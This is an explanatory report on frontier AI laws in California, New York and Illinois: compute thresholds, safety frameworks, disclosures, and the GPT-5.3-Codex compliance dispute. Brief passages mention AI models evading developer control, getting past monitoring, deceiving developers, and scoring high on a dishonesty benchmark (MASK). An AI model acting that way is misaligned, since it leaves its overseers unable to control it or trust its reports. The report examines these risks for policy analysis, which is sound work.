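# State Regulation of Frontier AI Models in the United States, and Whether It Is Premature

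## How US states came to regulate frontier AI

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California passed the first, and New York and Illinois followed with statutes that copy much of its wording. Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills. The laws address a narrow set of dangers: a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Congress has passed no comparable law. Critics of the state laws, including large technology companies and the Trump administration, argue that states should not regulate these models, or should not do so yet.

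### What a frontier model is

All three states use the same definition of a frontier model, which New York and Illinois adopted from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to reach that threshold. The number comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

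A model's training, internal use and deployment are separate stages. In training, the developer runs data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how inputs become outputs. Later rounds of fine-tuning also count toward the 10^26 total. Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model, for example to write code, which can happen well before any release. Deployment means making the model available to third parties to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It does not include giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing.

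A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but only when it deploys one must it publish a transparency report, which describes the model and its intended uses. A company that trains a very capable model and keeps it in house therefore does not have to publish this report. However, SB 53 requires the biggest companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

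The law defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

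Large frontier developers must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state. A statute with these requirements is a disclosure law, and it does not set a level of safety that a model has to reach. A restrictive rule, by contrast, lets the state forbid, limit or stop the training or release of a model.

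### From bill to law

In each of these states, a bill must pass both chambers of the legislature before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto only with a supermajority.

Governors of New York can also use a procedure called the chapter amendment, which is essential to understanding the history of the state's AI law. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, describes how it works. A governor who dislikes part of a bill but wants to avoid the publicity of a veto negotiates changes in private with the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors. The governor signs the original bill and attaches a memo outlining the agreed changes. The legislature then passes a second bill that makes those changes, usually between January and March, and the governor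 signs that as well. In Reinvent Albany's invented example, legislators cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor signs on condition that they raise it to $12,000, and the limit is $2,000 for a few months. The agreement is informal and not binding, although Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which a chapter amendment had failed.

The changes can be large. New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes a process in which a legislature of 213 members passes bills in June and a much smaller group of officials reshapes them in December. The state's AI bill followed the same calendar.

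### Two tries in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, made the first serious attempt to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024 despite opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by actual risk (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

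Newsom also commissioned a report from a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The report came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency above all. Wiener drew on it for a second bill, SB 53, whose opening findings cite the report with approval. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Wiener's second version, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties that would have applied before training began, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy. The forum calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

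### New York signs one law and writes another

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted it to go further than the law California eventually adopted, SB 53, and to ban the release of unsafe models. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing their text almost word for word with that of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the two sides at first seemed deadlocked, because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and the legislators could not accept it.

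New York settled on the text of California's SB 53, with additions. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office would oversee the law. The final version dropped the ban on unsafe releases. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. Her accompanying memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), faulted the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Bores still considered the law a win because, in his view, it showed that states could go further than SB 53.

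Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the entire article that the December law had added to the state's business code. It also moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original, stricter text was due to take effect ninety days after signature, which would have been about March 19, so it seems to have been in force for roughly a week.

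### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois came next with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's alert, describes it as the country's third comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois hold about 20 percent of the country's population but about 40 percent of its AI market, which they considered enough to create a national standard in practice.

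The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The duty to publish a framework and the yearly compliance audit start on January 1, 2028. As of early December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force.

In CSIS's reading, the most demanding proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. SB 53 supports this reading. In the bill's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but justified a mandate on the grounds that not all of them did so consistently or fully enough. Illinois's requirement for outside audits fits this pattern less well, since earlier attempts to require them in California and New York had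 failed.

### Other states

The count of three leaves out Connecticut. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by the startup advocacy group Engine, Connecticut's legislature adopted SB 5 in 2026, combining rules for frontier developers with provisions on chatbots and the safety of young people.

In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced House Bill 4668 on June 24, 2025. It would require large developers to adopt safety protocols and undergo outside audits. According to LegiPlex's *House Bill 4668*, a committee reported it favorably that September, and the House referred it again a week later. It has moved little since. *HB 4668*, on the bill tracker LegiList, showed it in the Committee on Communications and Technology in March 2026, and CSIS, whose comparison runs through June, judged it not close to final approval.

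Massachusetts has a bill, S. 2630, that reproduces California's text, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. By the summer of 2026, the state Senate's version of an economic development bill included similar rules, as a proposed new chapter of state law. Senator Rush offered an amendment, printed as *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that would also require large frontier developers to publish a risk report. As of July 23, the rules were still a proposal.

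IAPP also lists frontier bills from the 2026 sessions in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and describes all three as going further than California's text. Utah's bill stalled after the White House told lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed," according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026).

### The objection that it is too soon

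The premature-regulation objection holds that states should not regulate frontier models yet, whether or not they should later. People who make this objection often mean different things, which can be separated into four claims.

1. States should leave the matter to Congress. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 on the ground that they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*.

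2. The evidence is too thin. Newsom's 2024 veto leaned on a version of this claim when he insisted that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science."

3. Waiting would give better rules. TechNet argued in this direction in Illinois, where its representative told a committee that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because no national standards or certifications yet existed.

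4. The laws slow innovation. The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that the bills there would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or other Asian economies, and President Trump has called a clutter of state rules too risky in the race with China.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. In the same letter that asked for better evidence, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, and that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Illinois bill while calling federal standards essential. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but backed Illinois's bill in 2026. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told Illinois senators that the federal government remained well placed to lead on frontier safety, and that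 Illinois, California and New York could also lead if they kept their laws aligned.

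## Which models and companies the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same test to decide whom to regulate. Their laws cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Applying the test

The general-purpose requirement excludes specialized systems. A model of DNA sequences trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably fall outside all three laws, because neither its data nor its output would be broad. This exclusion is slightly odd because the laws are concerned with biological weapons. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act had no such requirement.

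All of a model's training counts toward the 10^26 threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in the public archive AGORA, includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies." Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving training from the original run to later stages.

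A common estimate for the original run is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs:

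6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of the threshold. If the developer then uses 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.06 × 10^26, and the model counts as a frontier model.

Whether this example crosses the threshold depends on which parts of reinforcement learning count. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes the usual six. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations. Excluding generation lowers the total to 8.85 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The statutes have no explicit rule on this, although "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both generation and training.

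The revenue threshold counts gross revenue from every source, including affiliates (companies under common control), so a small laboratory inside a large conglomerate is a large frontier developer, while a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing yet to sell is not. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing that September. The committee explains that the bill has two tiers because companies with more resources can bear stricter duties, but every frontier developer should meet a minimum. The lighter duties apply regardless of revenue, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above $500 million.

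The laws apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, 2026) covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's statute has neither the geographic clause nor the exemptions. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, concludes that all three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer.

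### Building on another company's model

The laws are less clear about companies that retrain another company's model. Suppose a startup downloads the model from the example, which was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and does the reinforcement learning itself, using another 7 × 10^25. The finished model seems to be above the threshold, since the original run counts, but the startup may not be a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The startup itself used only 7 × 10^25 operations, which suggests that it has no duties. But the definition also refers to the counting rule, which includes the original run.

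The Illinois General Assembly shortened the definition to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." That wording leaves out whose computing power it was, so the startup looks more exposed in Illinois. A court would probably still hesitate to read any of the three laws so broadly, because anyone who downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it for a few hundred dollars would then be a frontier developer.

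Companies that don't change a model's weights are less likely to be covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. Under that reading, a business that connects its customer service software to ChatGPT is not a frontier developer.

SB 1047 had a clearer rule for retraining. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Smaller changes generally produced a "derivative," and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. The thresholds helped downstream companies tell whether they counted as developers, but the rule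 also made original developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

### Distilled models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version legislators passed that June, classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million.

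The final act has no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a newsletter on state legislation, concludes that distilled models now fall outside the law. CSIS suggests that the clause was deleted because developers might find other ways to make small and powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. That concern is sensible, but it supports a broader rule, which New York's legislators did not write.

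A distilled model counts as a frontier model if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The larger model's training very likely does not count toward that total, because the smaller model is a new model and not a modification of the larger one. A large frontier developer could therefore release a small model nearly as capable as its flagship without having to publish a transparency report for it. The only part of California's law that applies to models below the threshold is its protection for employees who report catastrophic risks, which covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

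### Cost, spending and other tests

Other bills, and the European Union's AI Act, draw the line differently.

| Law or bill | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations | Any developer; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, or a covered model after large-scale fine-tuning | Any developer |
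| First RAISE Act (New York, June 2025) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million in total spending on compute to train frontier models |
| HB 4668 (Michigan, pending) | General-purpose; at least one must have cost $5 million in compute | At least $100 million in compute for such models within 12 months |
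| SB 3444 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in compute | Any developer |
| EU AI Act, top tier | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Any provider |

As computing gets cheaper, less expensive models can reach a compute threshold but not a cost threshold. Suppose that 10^18 operations cost one dollar, so a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer would have to use twice as much computing to reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A bill that requires a model to meet both thresholds therefore keeps applying only to very expensive projects. The enacted laws have no cost threshold, so they will cover more and more models unless legislators raise the compute threshold. SB 3444, a rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have expanded coverage the most, because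 meeting either threshold was enough.

Cost is also easier to dispute than a count of operations. SB 1047 relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of cost, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. The first version of the RAISE Act counted only the final training run, so a company could leave out spending on experiments and failed attempts.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has no operations threshold and instead covers companies based on their spending over twelve months. A covered company must have a safety protocol for its foundation models, including the cheap ones, unless it can explain why a model poses limited risk. CSIS suspects that the sponsors had DeepSeek in mind here too, since R1's final training run was cheap but the research leading up to it was not.

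Michigan's test is a step toward regulating companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in 2025, with a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They reasoned that the risks come from a company's activities as a whole, including work on models it never releases, so the trigger should not be based on a single model. The $500 million revenue threshold in the enacted laws only partly achieves this. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws. Revenue can also be a poor guide to how much AI research a company does.

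### How many models are over the line

Developers do not have to publish their training compute, so every public count rests on estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models. Epoch estimates compute from a model's number of parameters and amount of training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. When those details are unavailable, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

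CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the state laws covered three models from two companies, while the EU's top tier covered about eighteen models.

The true number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher than three, since the list has none from Anthropic or Google. Yet CSIS also reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and that this led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The two companies' models are more likely missing because Epoch lacks the data to place them than because all of them are below the threshold. The count at the lower threshold also varies, as another Epoch list has 33 models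 at or above 10^25.

Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow well beyond the May count, to around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections extrapolate trends in Epoch's database, and their weakness is that they assume past growth will continue. They also include only notable models. As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, more of the models above it will be too ordinary for Epoch to track, so the total could be higher.

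Some recent data support that assumption. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the supply of new computing power would grow almost sixteenfold in three years. A training run that needs a large share of one company's chips today could be routine for many companies by 2029.

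New York should soon provide a better count of companies, though not of models. Once the law is in force, the state's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, while SB 1047 gave the public a false sense of security. The expert group he then appointed agreed that no single threshold is adequate. The Assembly committee quoted the group on this point and added that as training becomes more efficient, producing a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute.

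Giving a trained model more time to work on a problem, or software tools to use, can also often let it do more without adding to the training compute that the laws count. According to another of Epoch's October findings, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. Some of those open models may well have used less than 10^26 operations. If so, hacking abilities that first appear in models above that threshold are available in models below it within a year.

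The usual reply is that compute is only a first filter and does not have to measure danger. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, with one multiplication. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is slow and expensive, and it can't be done until the model exists. The threshold determines which companies have to look for dangerous abilities, and the largest of them must explain in their frameworks how they do it. SB 53 lists what California should consider before changing the definition, including whether developers can tell in advance that it applies to them, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two but badly on verification, as Epoch's guesswork shows.

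This reply is convincing against the complaint that the laws cover harmless models, because a smaller company with a harmless frontier model mostly has to publish a short report. It is much weaker against Newsom's complaint, because if a dangerous model is below the threshold, these laws don't require anyone to test it. California's legislators conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

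The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office place a model below 10^25 operations in the top tier. The criteria, as the committee summarizes them, include the size of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to models that the numerical thresholds miss. This makes the rules less predictable, since a developer whose model is below 10^25 operations cannot be sure it will stay outside the top tier.

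### Who can change the threshold

No state agency has an express power to change the 10^26 figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It may propose criteria based on what models can do and must follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027.

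New York's office must issue a report each year starting in 2028 with any updates it recommends, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same starting in 2029. The New York office can also write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. Its rules might clarify how to count compute, for instance in reinforcement learning, but probably could not replace a number set in the statute. Michigan's bill has no procedure for updates, and its dollar amounts do not rise with inflation.

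A 2026 executive order on voluntary federal testing of frontier models sets no compute threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to the article on Mondaq. The states' reports will arrive a year apart and go to three different legislatures, so the shared definition will last only if all three make the same changes or if none of them makes any.

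## Safety frameworks and disclosures at release

SB 53 mainly requires a company over both the compute and revenue thresholds to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The state sets no safety level, so the company decides what it will do about catastrophic risk and is then legally bound by that decision.

### What goes into a framework

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, which appear in AGORA's copy of the statute. Four of them follow the path of a model toward release:

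- how the company sets thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them
- which mitigations it applies when a model does, such as training it to refuse certain requests
- how it reviews the tests and mitigations before deploying the model or using it extensively in house
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the mitigations

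The company must also explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by staff or outsiders, and how it addresses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Finally, it must explain how it responds to critical safety incidents, uses internal governance to make sure staff follow the framework, uses national and international standards, and updates the framework.

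SB 53 doesn't prescribe how companies must handle any of these topics. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require it to hire an assessor. Legislators chose this loose wording over a stricter earlier version, which, according to the bill's drafting history, would have required a safety protocol that described the company's testing procedures "in specific detail." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the September 2025 version "very light-touch."

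Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No state office has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently weaken its framework on March 1, release a model under the weaker version on March 2, and wait until March 31 to publish the change and its justification.

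### How a promise becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and the attorney general can sue it. Suppose a company writes that outside experts will test every new frontier model for two weeks before release. The statute doesn't require such testing, but the company would break the law if it released a model after only one week. If the company had promised outside testing "where appropriate," the same release would probably have been legal.

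The second part of the mechanism bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Because this exemption covers only statements, it does not protect a company that breaks its own framework after honestly misreading it, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

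### Reports at release

Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would be on a product page anyway. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips the report does not face the law's fine.

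Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can put these summaries in a system card, the document that major developers already publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

A new report is also due when a company deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The company explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Since developers update their models frequently, this gives them considerable control over how often they must report.

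Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, every quarter unless a company writes to the office with another reasonable schedule. These summaries are not public. Only staff who need the information may see them, and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. The office must publish yearly statistics on critical safety incidents but not on the summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have sent them or how much they contain. The duty covers only a summary of "any assessment" that exists, so how often a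 company assesses internal risk depends on its own framework.

### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act adopts these duties in nearly the same words. The main difference is that its new office can write rules, so it could ask for more detail later without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to do that.

The Illinois General Assembly copied the ten topics, the yearly review and the 30-day rule, but made several changes around them:

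- The transparency report has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply as soon as the act takes effect, a year before the framework duty. During that year, large developers would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require.
- Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily.
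- A company that wants its own schedule for internal-use summaries must notify the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency. The agency also seems to have a say in the schedule, although the sentence is badly written and could mean that it only has to agree to updates.
- Giving a model to outsiders mainly for research does not count as deployment. California exempts only development and evaluation.
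- The outside auditor may read the unredacted documents.
- The disclosure statement lists a large developer's names, offices and major owners. Without a current one, the company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

A company can satisfy all three states with one framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized."

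### What companies have published

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

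Anthropic had used a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explained that this policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. The new compliance framework would be the document that counted legally.

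OpenAI made a similar division five months later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is by its own terms the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53, and also serves as a public summary for the EU's code of practice. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

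Companies have sensible reasons to write a separate document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm," which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. The older policy also left nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research, while the statute lists them alongside biological weapons. A company that relied on the older policy alone might leave out risks that the statute covers.

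But the division also lets a company prevent the attorney general from enforcing its most demanding promises. This is Gallagher's main complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a review of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. Gallagher found Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations attached to them.

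In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the voluntary policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "enormous" pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was to slow down while competitors kept going. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also cited competitors.

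This is the clearest case of a company loosening its commitments since SB 53 took effect. The 30-day rule apparently did not apply, because the voluntary policy was not the framework SB 53 requires. Two months earlier, Anthropic had argued that the law would keep companies from abandoning such commitments quietly. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, but it was free to drop the promise, and probably could have done so under SB 53 too, as long as it published the change and a justification.

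Gallagher's other cases are about how companies apply their rules. On February 12, 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is right, and the model was above the compute threshold, Google's transparency report was a week late. The evidence is circumstantial, and Google's account contradicts Gallagher's inference.

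In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The release predates SB 53, but it would be the easiest case for the attorney general to enforce under that law, because a numerical limit leaves little to dispute. The next xAI model in the review, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

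All of this comes from one advocacy group, which also made the main public accusation under SB 53. Wider evidence is limited. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 but found it uncertain how well the frameworks work.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical," and this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

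OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the rating as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for the previous Codex model.

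The dispute is over which safeguards that rating required. The Preparedness Framework has a table with separate columns for a model's ability, the resulting risk and the required safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI required protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment," with no further condition. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against it. In the risk column, OpenAI warned that a model that could get past its monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

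The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without these protections, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The allegation had some support in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

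OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the protections are necessary only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In a note in the system card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. Neither did Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two independent writers on AI whom Gallagher cites.

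The framework's text better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading applies a condition from the column on risks to the column on safeguards. It also makes the entry nearly redundant, because a second table covers long-range autonomy separately and already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. But the text is somewhat ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, read the cybersecurity rule as the Midas Project does, but qualified that reading with "probably." OpenAI's reading also fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to sabotage its developer.

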